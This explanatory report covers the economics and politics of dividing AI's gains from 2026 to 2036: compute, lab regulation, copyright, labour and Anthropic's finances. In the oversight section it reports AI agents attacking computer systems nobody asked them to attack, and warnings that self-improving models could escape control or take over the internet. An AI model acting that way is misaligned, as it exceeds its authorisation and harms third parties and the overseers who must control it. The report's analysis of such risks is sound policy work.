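# Who gains from AI: the politics of compute access, lab regulation, training-data copyright and labour protection, 2026 to 2036

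## How the gains from AI reach people, and who sets the rules

Products built on artificial intelligence (AI), such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, write text and software, answer questions and do a growing range of office work. Several groups share the money customers pay for these products and the time they save: the companies that develop the models, those that supply chips and data centres, businesses that use AI, their workers, the writers and artists whose works were used in training, and the public through taxes. How these gains are divided depends partly on technology and partly on law and bargaining. Between 2026 and 2036, governments, courts, employers and unions face four decisions that directly affect the division.

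### The four decisions

One decision is who may use large-scale computing. "Compute" means the specialised chips, and the data centres and power behind them, that companies use to train and run AI models. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as hyperscalers, own very large fleets of data centres. Governments can widen or narrow access by building public computing centres, granting grid connections, controlling chip exports or policing cloud contracts. If a biotechnology start-up rents chips from a public centre at half the market price, it gains the discount and taxpayers cover it. The chip maker still receives the going rate from the centre, but if chips are scarce, some private customer goes without.

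Governments must also decide what to require of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Laws usually define these companies by training compute, revenue or both. Suppose a law requires an outside audit that costs $10 million a year (an invented figure). A developer with yearly sales of $50 million would spend a fifth of them on the audit. For Anthropic, the bill would be less than 0.1% of the $16.8 billion it took in during the third quarter of 2026 alone, a Bloomberg figure cited by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If the law exempted the smaller developer, only the larger one would bear the cost. Auditors would gain, and so would the public if an audit prevented harm. Critics of such laws worry about regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

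Developers train AI models on books, articles, images and music, much of it protected by copyright. In the United States, whether this is legal depends on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without the owner's consent. Judges apply it case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. The EU and Japan have text-and-data-mining exceptions, which allow copying for computer analysis by statute. The EU's version lets owners opt out of commercial uses. If a court required a licence, a newspaper group might license its archive to a developer for $20 million. A freelance reporter who had signed away her rights years ago would get nothing, and a small developer that couldn't afford the archive would train a worse model.

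The last decision is how to protect workers, through dismissal rules, consultation before an employer brings in new software, limits on automated management and the right to bargain collectively. If AI lets 60 people at a call centre handle calls that used to need 100, an owner not bound by such protections may dismiss the other 40 and keep the saving. Under a union contract that bars layoffs and shortens the working week, all 100 keep their pay and gain free time. The owner then forgoes the saving, and the centre's clients may miss out on a lower price.

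### Five channels

A saving made with AI can reach people through lower prices and better products, wages, profits and rents, payments to the owners of inputs such as data and land, or taxes. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) describes an experiment in which college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, first unaided and then with AI. Average time fell by 40% and quality rose by 18%, and the people who had done worst unaided improved most. Suppose a client pays a consultancy $1,000 for a report that takes ten hours. If AI cuts the time by the same 40%, the saving is worth $400 at the old hourly rate, but the experiment does not show who would get it.

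If rival consultancies have the same tool and compete for the client, the price falls towards $600 plus the cost of the tool, and the client gains. Gains to buyers reach the most people, because everyone buys things. They are also the hardest gains to see in the statistics. National income counts payments, so a free or much improved product can leave people better off without raising national income.

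The consultant may instead keep her old fee for six hours' work, if she bargains well or if people who use AI skilfully are scarce. Such gains are uneven at first. In a Federal Reserve survey that Barr cites, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, against 10% of those with a high-school degree or less. Graduates may not always keep this advantage, because where AI replaces labour instead of assisting it, workers whose work it cannot imitate fare better.

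If neither clients nor staff have much bargaining power, the consultancy keeps the $400 as profit. If the developer has no serious rival, it could instead raise the subscription price until little of the saving remained for anyone else. Economists call this extra income rent, which means income beyond what was needed to bring a good or service to market, usually earned because something keeps competitors out. Profits and rents go to owners, and ownership is concentrated. By Barr's figures, the bottom half of US households hold less than 3% of wealth, the top 10% hold 59% and the top 0.1% hold 15%. These figures include houses, which are more widely owned than company stock, so corporate profits are probably more concentrated among rich households than the figures suggest.

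Owners of scarce inputs collect a share before any profit appears. A landowner near a spare grid connection, a power company with capacity to sell and a publisher whose archive developers may not copy freely can all charge more. Whether data counts as a scarce input depends on the copyright decision. Finally, governments can tax the consultancy, the consultant or the developer, and spend the money on people who had no part in the transaction. Taxing market income and passing it on as cash, services or public assets is called redistribution. Predistribution changes what people earn in the market to begin with, through ownership, competition or bargaining rules.

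### One payment through the chain

The question of who keeps what also arises between businesses. A law firm might pay $100 for a drafting tool from a company that rents its model from a developer such as Anthropic instead of training its own. The company that sells the tool (the application) might pass on $50 to the developer, to use an illustrative figure. If the law firm subscribed to Claude directly, the whole $100 would go to the developer first.

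Anthropic had to publish its finances in a prospectus, the S-1, before it sold shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and compute costs of $5.6 billion, or 48 cents of each dollar of revenue. Two quarters earlier, the company had taken in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute. Its adjusted operating profit was 10% of revenue over the first half of 2026, and Mowshowitz gives 11% for the third quarter. The adjusted figure somewhat overstates profit because it leaves out pay in shares, which is a cost to the other shareholders and a gain to staff. It also leaves out the change in value of Anthropic's convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares), which is the main reason the formal accounts show an $80 billion loss for the half-year.

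Next, the cloud owner receives $24. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of the cost of a data centre, according to Tully. If we also assume that $15 of the $24 goes to recover that cost, $12 of that $15 has already gone to equipment makers.

| Stage | Receives | Passes on | Keeps, or spends elsewhere | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | $100 | $50 | $50: staff, marketing, profit | Illustrative |
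| Model developer | $50 | $24 | $5 adjusted profit, $21 other costs | Anthropic's 2026 ratios, from Tully |
| Cloud owner | $24 | $12 | $12: buildings, power, staff, interest, profit | 80% equipment share from Tully; rest illustrative |
| Makers of chips and equipment | $12 | – | $12: suppliers, staff, profit | Illustrative |

Rent can arise at every stage. An application can earn it when customers' files and habits are hard to move. A developer can earn it by being ahead of its rivals, though open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run, limit what it can charge for older abilities. Cloud owners have sites and grid connections that a newcomer would wait years for. Chip makers have designs and factory capacity that few others can match, and they can charge more while orders exceed supply. Some of that money leaves the country where the customer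 lives. James Hamilton, in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), points out that much US spending on AI investment went on imported goods, so it added less to American output than the total spending suggests.

A 10% or 11% margin does not suggest that developers are collecting large rents, at least not yet. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show even less sign of them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion, figures that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar that customers paid. Close to half of its costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier and a major shareholder. That year, investors' money kept the service cheap for users and provided cloud revenue for Microsoft, with little sign of a surplus for OpenAI.

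Investors expect this to change. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and the Associated Press put the company's value after the first day at roughly $1.75 trillion, nearly 240 times its annualized third-quarter adjusted operating profit. With a margin of 11% on today's sales, shareholders are betting on far larger sales, higher margins or both. Whether high margins last depends on how much competition there is.

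The developer's owners also carry much of the risk. Tully counts $630 billion of compute contracts in the prospectus, of which $441 billion (70%) cannot be cancelled; Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. Contracts of this size are one source of lock-in, in which an arrangement becomes hard to reverse because investments, contracts, precedents or interests have formed around it. If demand falls short, the developer's owners lose first, and the cloud owner loses only if the developer cannot pay.

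Amazon, Microsoft and Google also resell Anthropic's models through their own clouds. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, this affects how comparable revenue figures are. If a cloud owner sells $100 of Claude and keeps $20 (again an invented split), the developer's revenue from the same sale is $100 on a gross basis and $80 on a net one.

### The labour share

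The labour share is the part of national income that employees across the economy receive as wages and benefits. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 49.6% of US gross domestic income, according to Commerce Department data in International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the fourth quarter is similar, 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

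One percentage point of US gross domestic income is about $315 billion a year, or about $2,000 per employee if spread evenly over roughly 160 million American employees. This is based on an annual rate of $31.5 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, from FRED's *Gross Domestic Income*, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's copy of the official series. International Business Times gives a rounder, more recent figure of $33 trillion for the whole economy, which raises the total to $330 billion but still comes to about $2,000 per employee.

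A smaller share is not the same as smaller pay. If an economy grows from 100 to 104 while pay rises from 50 to 51.5, workers have more than before and their share has dropped to 49.5%. The arithmetic behind this is short. With *w* for hourly pay, *H* for hours worked, *P* for the price of output and *Y* for its quantity:

labour share = (*w* × *H*) / (*P* × *Y*) = (*w* / *P*) / (*Y* / *H*)

The last fraction is real hourly pay divided by productivity, so the share falls whenever pay grows more slowly than output per hour. In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before. To keep their share, workers in those businesses needed the same 2.1% rise in real hourly pay, measured against the prices of what the businesses sell.

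The dates suggest that AI did not cause most of the fall in labour's share of income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives the share for nonfarm businesses only, so its figure differs from the 49.6%. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) traces the same series back to a high of 66.2% in late 1960. Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54% and 57%, so at least nine points of the thirteen-point drop happened before chatbot subscriptions existed. *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) names automation, globalisation and weaker unions as causes, all of which predate today's AI models.

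The last few points of the decline are harder to attribute. The fall has been quick recently, from 53.7% to 52.8% in one quarter (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). Profits, meanwhile, rose by $384.0 billion in the second quarter and another $206.0 billion in the third (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). Some of that surely came from AI, through firms that sell chips and cloud services. Yet Barr said in November that AI had so far caused "relatively little displacement" of workers (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026), and AI developers are still small relative to the economy. Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate is about $67 billion a year, or 0.2% of national income. That figure excludes the profits of its suppliers and of any company using AI to hold down its payroll, so AI's contribution may well be larger,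 but nobody has yet separated it from other causes.

Barr fears that the leaders in AI may pull further ahead, though he offers this as a scenario, not a forecast. In his July speech, drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, he notes that AI rewards scale in data and computing power and speeds up the development of better AI. In his November remarks, as reported in IANS's *US* (2026), he says that how the gains are shared depends on competition, on workers' bargaining power and on whether AI replaces people or helps them. He credits competition among AI companies with keeping access fairly broad so far.

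### Who decides

Barr says the Federal Reserve controls none of these policies. Congress has the widest powers in the United States. It can tax, fund public compute, rewrite copyright and labour law, set duties for developers, and override state laws on the same subjects (pre-emption). Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state rules to continue but sees an opening for a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe. It is unclear how much AI influenced the vote. Reuters attributes the results partly to a backlash against the rapid AI build-out, while Smith says AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. Developers also had an interest in the result, and money can enter such races through super PACs, committees that may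 raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

The new majorities will choose committee chairs, summon witnesses and decide which bills reach a vote. But they cannot legislate alone, because President Trump can veto a bill and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster. Developers would like a pre-emption law, but passing one now requires Democratic votes. A strict federal law, which they would dislike, needs either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

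The rules for AI can change a lot without a new act of Congress. The White House directs the agencies that license chip exports, buy AI for the government and enforce competition and labour law, and it can change course faster than Congress. States write their own rules on consumer protection, employment and the siting of data centres wherever federal law leaves room. Courts decide what fair use covers and whether a state law or an agency order stands. A single appeal ruling on copyright could move more money than most bills.

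The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and can fine companies that break them. Its powers cover American developers because they sell in Europe. Britain, India, Japan and China make their own choices on compute access, lab regulation, training-data copyright and labour protection.

Unions and employers settle much of what remains through collective agreements, which can set how a company introduces AI and what staff get in return without new legislation. But only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union. In most US workplaces, the employer alone decides how to use AI and how to divide the savings, limited by the law and by the need to pay enough to keep staff.

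## The case for fast building under light national rules

The White House, many technology investors and several free-market institutes believe that AI will benefit the public most if companies can build quickly and compete for customers. They want one set of national rules instead of fifty sets of state rules, consider it lawful to train models on copyrighted works, and would offer workers training instead of new legal protections. To promote this view, the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched with $100 million, according to Fortune (2025). In its founding statement, the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China take the lead in AI.

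### The argument

The case starts with price competition. Developers bill by the token, a short fragment of text, and customers tend to choose the cheaper of two developers that offer similar work. A developer that cuts the cost of running its models therefore has to pass on some of the saving or lose business. Two pricing decisions in the summer of 2026, neither ordered by a regulator, fit this account. Google launched Gemini 3.6 Flash, a mid-tier model, in July at $1.50 per million input tokens and halved the price within weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Anthropic called off a price rise it had already announced.

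Supporters fear that regulation would weaken this competition, because fixed costs, such as the audit in the earlier example, burden small companies most. Perault (2025), writing for a16z in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, points out that a big platform may have hundreds of lawyers, while some start-ups have no full-time lawyer and must take engineers off the product to comply. If start-ups give up, incumbents have fewer rivals and can charge customers more. One answer is to exempt small developers, and a16z itself proposes in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* to spare less powerful models from disclosure rules. That meets much of the objection, although a start-up that hopes to train a frontier model must still budget for losing the exemption.

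Compliance costs could multiply if all fifty states set their own rules. If each required a separate report on every new model, at an invented figure of $100,000 per report, the full set would cost $5 million per model. That is perhaps a year's payroll for a start-up, but only about forty minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. This is close to a worst case, since states often copy one another's laws and a developer can sometimes satisfy all of them by following the strictest. Perault worries more about rules that conflict. He compares the situation to a messaging company having to offer one product in Florida and another in California, and thinks even a handful of states could create this problem for AI.

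The last step in the argument concerns China. Perault argues that if American developers spend their resources on complying with state laws, users will get their AI from abroad. He wrote just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that some American policymakers compared to Sputnik. President Trump made a similar point in May 2026, when he called off the signing of an order on AI oversight. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes him as saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

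The case for staying ahead of China rests on national income and security, not on the argument about consumers. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, notes that a price war among Chinese developers may be making AI cheaper everywhere, which benefits American customers. American developers' shareholders and staff would lose, as would the Treasury that taxes them. Few American businesses have switched so far. Only 3.6% of those using Ramp, a corporate-spending platform, use open-source or Chinese models.

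### What supporters ask for

The administration set out its strategy in July 2025 in an AI Action Plan, which contains over 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure and international policy (White House, 2025). It made its requests to Congress in March 2026 in the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

Supporters of fast building want to increase the supply of compute. The White House wants faster federal permits, so that developers can build or buy power generation at their data centres, and wants Congress to ensure that households' electricity bills don't rise as a result. It would leave zoning to the states, so local opposition could still stop a data centre. a16z also proposes a publicly funded National AI Competitiveness Institute to give start-ups and researchers access to compute and datasets, an unusually interventionist idea for this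 camp.

The White House wants no new federal rulemaking body for frontier developers. Existing agencies would oversee AI in their own fields, alongside industry-led standards. States could not regulate model development or penalise a developer for a third party's unlawful use of its model, but they would keep their general laws against fraud and their protections for consumers and children. If a swindler used a model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the state could prosecute the swindler but not fine the developer. The pensioner would probably bear the loss unless the swindler could repay the money. a16z would add a short national disclosure standard covering details such as who built a model, when its training data ends and what it is for.

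The administration believes that training on copyrighted material is lawful, but wants the courts to settle the question and Congress to stay out of it. Congress could still let copyright owners negotiate payment as a group without breaking antitrust law, so long as it did not say when developers need a licence. Group bargaining would gain owners little if the courts sided with developers, who could then train without paying. Such a ruling would also help small developers, who could use the same published works as their richest competitors.

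Workers would get help adapting to AI. The White House asks Congress to add AI to existing training programmes and apprenticeships by "non-regulatory methods" and to fund more research on how AI changes the tasks people do. a16z wants to modernise the 80-year-old National Apprenticeship Act. Neither proposes stronger dismissal protection or bargaining rights. Under these proposals, the 40 call-centre workers in the earlier example could take a course but would have no claim on the money their employer saved.

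Since March the administration has relied more on voluntary measures. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June Trump signed a revised version of the order he had dropped. The Commerce Department has since reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google under a voluntary process. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms of a September White House gathering with technology executives as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A task force now has 120 days to recommend next steps.

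*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, the task force's co-chair, argues that a fixed law could be obsolete as soon as it passed. He and other officials expect outside audits and direct reports to company boards to work almost as well as government oversight, because securities law can punish companies that ignore or hide what they learn. But securities law mainly protects investors, and a member of the public harmed by a model would usually need a different legal claim. Kupor's argument also counts against the March framework's federal ban on state rules for AI development, because the ban would be a fixed law too, and Congress would have to write it with today's knowledge.

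### How much do innovators keep?

The best-known estimate behind the consumer-benefit argument comes from a 2004 paper by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. He calculated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. AIER, a free-market research institute, stresses that the other 97.8% went to someone else, mostly consumers.

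Nordhaus did not follow individual inventions. He used national data on productivity, prices and profits for businesses outside farming, and estimated how much of the value of higher productivity stayed with companies as extra profit instead of reaching buyers through lower prices. As NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* explains, the result has two parts. Innovators keep about 7% of the value at first, and that share then fades, by Nordhaus's reckoning at around 20% a year, as rivals catch up. In a simplified version, let *a* be the share kept at first, *d* the rate at which it fades and *r* the discount rate, which makes later gains count for less:

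share kept over time = *a* × *r* / (*r* + *d*)

With a discount rate of 9%, this gives 0.07 × 0.09 / 0.29, or 2.2%.

The average may not fit frontier AI. It covers shops, factories and airlines, where competitors could often copy a good idea. The leading AI developers are few and keep their best models' parameters secret. High costs also keep newcomers out. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Part of that pays for training, which a developer must finance before it sells anything. If competition pushed the price down to the cost of answering one more question, no developer would recover its training costs, and some would leave the market. The survivors could then charge more, but some of the increase would repay training costs, so not all of it would be rent.

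A lasting lead would matter more than a high launch price. By the same formula, a developer that kept 30% of the value at first would keep 19% over time if its share faded at 5% a year. If rivals caught up so fast that the share faded at 100% a year, it would keep only 2.5%, close to Nordhaus's average.

Nordhaus tested his estimate against the internet boom. Shares in "new economy" companies gained about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000, which might have made sense if those companies could keep 90% of the value they created. His estimate of 2.2% suggested that they could not. If Anthropic's first-day market value of roughly $1.75 trillion were likewise 2.2% of what its products are worth to society, the total would be about $80 trillion. At a 9% discount rate, that is some $7 trillion a year from one company, or more than a fifth of US national income. Anthropic sells worldwide and the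 benefits may be enormous, but it seems more likely that shareholders expect to keep far more than 2%, or that they have overpaid.

Even if the 2.2% figure applied to AI, it would only describe how the gains are split between innovators and everyone else. A dismissed call-centre worker may pay a little less for many things and still be much worse off.

### The fall in prices

Supporters have a good reply to doubts about competition, which is that the price of any given level of AI ability has kept falling. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with models' scores on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. It compared the cost of running a whole test, because newer models often use more tokens to reach an answer. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell by a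 factor of five to ten each year. The software result is the least certain because it rests on only 21 price points.

A falling price alone does not show that competition is working, because developers' costs fell too. Gundlach and colleagues therefore looked separately at open-weight models, which should sell for little more than they cost to run. Prices of closed models fell slightly faster, which suggests that their developers' margins shrank. Better algorithms caused most of the decline, cutting prices by a factor of about three a year, while cheaper hardware and competition contributed less.

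But the same researchers found that the cost of running frontier models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. A customer who paid $100 for a job one year might pay $10 to $20 for the same quality the next, or $300 to $1,800 for the best model available. Users do gain, but a business whose rivals all use the latest model may not be able to wait for prices to fall.

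More recent figures also point to falling prices. Roytburg reports, using Ramp's data, that American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September, a drop of 41%. Part of that drop came from customers moving to cheaper models, so it overstates how much developers cut their prices. Still, customers' ability to switch to cheaper models limits what a developer can charge. Anthropic's average price was 90 cents and OpenAI's was 48 cents. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, thinks Anthropic has some pricing power but is losing it.

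Earlier in the year, however, rental prices for Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months, according to the investor Tunguz (2026), and Anthropic limited its newest model to roughly forty organisations, partly for lack of capacity. Suppliers can evidently raise prices while developers compete. Investors were still subsidising users, as they had in 2025. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI was on course to burn $14 billion in the year. The price record is therefore good evidence that users gain while several well-funded developers compete, but weaker evidence about what would happen if only one or two were left.

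### Disagreements among supporters

a16z presents itself as the champion of start-ups against the largest technology companies. In an essay on what it calls the precautionary empire, a16z accuses "legacy corporations" of funding safety campaigns in order to hold back competitors. It calls this a case of "baptists and bootleggers", after the idea that preachers and illegal sellers of alcohol both supported bans on legal sales. The firm also doesn't want start-ups or consumers to pay for the hyperscalers' energy needs. Yet it funds Leading the Future alongside the president of OpenAI, one of the largest developers. Both want a single federal rulebook, but they may disagree about what should be in it.

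Chip exports also divide the camp. The Action Plan promotes sales of American AI to allies and tightens restrictions on "countries of concern", according to Fenwick's *Trump Administration Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan*. Chip makers lose revenue when the government blocks a sale, but those most worried about China believe that allowing it would help a rival. Developers that compete for scarce chips have their own reason to favour restrictions.

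Curi reports that, within the administration, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles have encouraged some oversight, while the investor David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael fear that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. Perault wants Congress to take the lead on intellectual-property liability, including copyright, while the White House would leave it to the courts.

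Many Republicans outside the White House don't accept the plan to override the states. According to The Daily Upside, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, intends to go ahead with consumer protections for AI, and nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a South Carolina Republican legislator's letter defending state AI laws. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn's draft bill shares most of the White House's priorities but differs on copyright and developers' liability, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

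## The case for binding oversight of the largest developers

Safety organisations, many AI researchers and some people inside the industry think lawmakers should first regulate the companies that train the most capable models. They include the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Public First, a political network that opposes Leading the Future and takes money from Anthropic, makes the same case to voters, and Anthropic makes it in its own policy papers. These advocates mostly warn of catastrophe, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control. But their case is also about who benefits from AI, because a developer keeps the profit from a risky release while the harm can fall on anyone, and whoever controls the strongest systems may gain power over everyone who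 needs them.

### Private profit, shared harm

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a recent example, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the damage was minimal. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's judgement about a rival's accident, though he adds that Anthropic has had similar, milder incidents.

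A developer might take such a risk even if it calculated correctly. Suppose, using invented figures, that it can release a model today for a profit of $300 million, and customers value the model at $200 million more than they pay. There is a 1% chance that the model causes $100 billion of damage to other people, an average loss of $1 billion. The developer could pay at most $5 billion before going bankrupt, so its own average loss is only $50 million. Three months of testing and repairs would cut the chance of disaster to 0.1%, but the delay would cost the developer $120 million and its customers $60 million.

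| Average result, $ million | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | +250 | +175 |
| Customers | +200 | +140 |
| Everyone else | −950 | −95 |
| Society as a whole | −500 | +220 |

Releasing now leaves the developer $75 million better off and society $720 million worse off. This result depends heavily on the assumed 1% chance of disaster. If testing always removes nine-tenths of the risk, it is worth the cost only when that chance is above 0.2%. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented accident that precisely, and the developer has most of the relevant evidence. This is one reason supporters want outsiders to examine models.

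Governments could make developers pay for the harm they cause. Bengio has asked for both liability and transparency, according to Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*. But a court cannot collect more than a company owns. Even Anthropic, with a market value of well over a trillion dollars, might be unable to cover the damage from a major disaster, because its shares would lose much of their value afterwards. Victims would also have to show which model had harmed them. Supporters of binding oversight therefore want checks before release as well as compensation afterwards.

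Competition makes caution more expensive. If a rival releases its model while the developer in the example is still testing, the developer loses customers as well as three months of sales. Bengio, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*, says that even well-meaning companies race because they would otherwise disappear, and that only rules for all of them can change this. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that both Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety (Fortune, 2026). A rule requiring every developer to test would reduce what each one loses by testing, because no rival could use the delay to get ahead.

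Supporters of fast building believe competition is how AI's gains reach the public. Competition can push developers to lower their prices, but the same pressure can also lead them to do less testing.

### Power over governments, customers and workers

The second concern is that developers could gain too much power over government, a risk that would remain even if no model ever caused an accident. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that AI may become the main source of economic and military power and that companies could capture the state, as the East India Company did. A government that depends on one developer is already in a weaker position. Anthropic's companion page of the same title credits the company's Mythos Preview model with finding thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system. A ministry that relied on such a model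 to protect hospitals and power grids would hesitate to ban it or fine its owner heavily.

Customers face a similar problem. When Anthropic restricted access to its newest model earlier in 2026, it decided which companies would go without it. Workers lose bargaining power less directly, through their employers. A call-centre employee's threat to resign, for example, counts for less once her employer can rent AI to do her work.

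These advantages would fade if rivals caught up quickly, but supporters of oversight worry that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, will prevent that. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the safety advocate Nathan Calvin cites a measure by which Claude already leads 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. If the leader's models speed up its research more than its rivals' models speed up theirs, its lead could last for years. Under the formula used earlier for innovators' profits, a developer that keeps 30% of the value at first, and whose share fades at only 1% a year, keeps 27% over time.

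The argument about power is plausible, but most of the proposed laws would do little to limit that power. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons does not stop its developer from charging high prices or choosing its customers. It does give officials their own information about what the model can do, so they need not rely on the developer's word. Limits on self-improvement would address the problem more directly, although a limit that applied equally to every company could leave the leader in front. The externality argument therefore gives binding oversight much stronger support than the argument about power does.

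One proposal from Amodei would deal with unequal power directly by giving anyone facing a lawsuit or regulatory action by the government a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government is using against them.

### The demands, and the gaps

Anthropic's demands for regulation of frontier developers have grown quickly. In 2025 it supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures. By June 2026 Amodei wanted developers to face something like the US aviation regulator, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published the same month, proposed outside evaluation of covered models, fines that rise with worldwide revenue, and a government power to block or deter dangerous releases. The rules would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend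 over $1 billion on AI research. The developer with $50 million in sales in the earlier audit example would be exempt unless its research spending exceeded that threshold.

In November Amodei went further, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. He now wants the government to be able to stop dangerous training and internal use as well as public releases. He also wants a "speed limit" on self-improvement and some control over how fast the whole industry advances. Legislators have been more cautious. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law.

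The position on compute is mainly about security. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and free trade in chips among allied democracies. He also thinks AI companies should absorb any rise in electricity prices that their data centres cause, which would protect households near them. His June essay has no plan to give start-ups or universities more computing power.

Oversight could also narrow access to models. In a talk titled *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio grants that open-weight models spread power and help safety researchers, including his own group. But anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards, so a dangerous one cannot be recalled. Mistral, a French developer that publishes its models' weights, objects to a handful of companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety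 pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes this objection from Mistral's reply to a critical safety ranking. Mistral has a commercial interest in making the objection, but customers share part of that interest, because a law that kept the best open-weight models off the market would remove competitors that now limit closed developers' prices.

The case for binding oversight offers almost nothing on copyright. Copyright is not among the five policy areas in Amodei's June essay, and Anthropic, which trains on published works, has little reason to raise it. Copying a novel without permission is also a different kind of harm from a cyberattack, and a safety test would not detect it, so a developer could pass every test Anthropic proposes without paying authors anything.

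Safety proposals often leave out labour too. Anthropic's are an exception, partly because Amodei thinks AI may cause large and lasting job losses. He suggests wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and grants for training. If demand for labour fell permanently, he would add long-term income support, perhaps financed by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Suppose one of the 40 dismissed call-centre workers moved from a $40,000 job to a $30,000 one, and wage insurance covered half the difference. She would receive $5,000 a year from the public or from whoever paid the levy, while her old employer kept the saving. Amodei does not propose giving workers a stronger right to bargain over that saving.

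### Can a frontier developer be trusted to ask for regulation?

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the organisers' more specific charges that Anthropic presented self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropped its commitment to pause on its own if necessary, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

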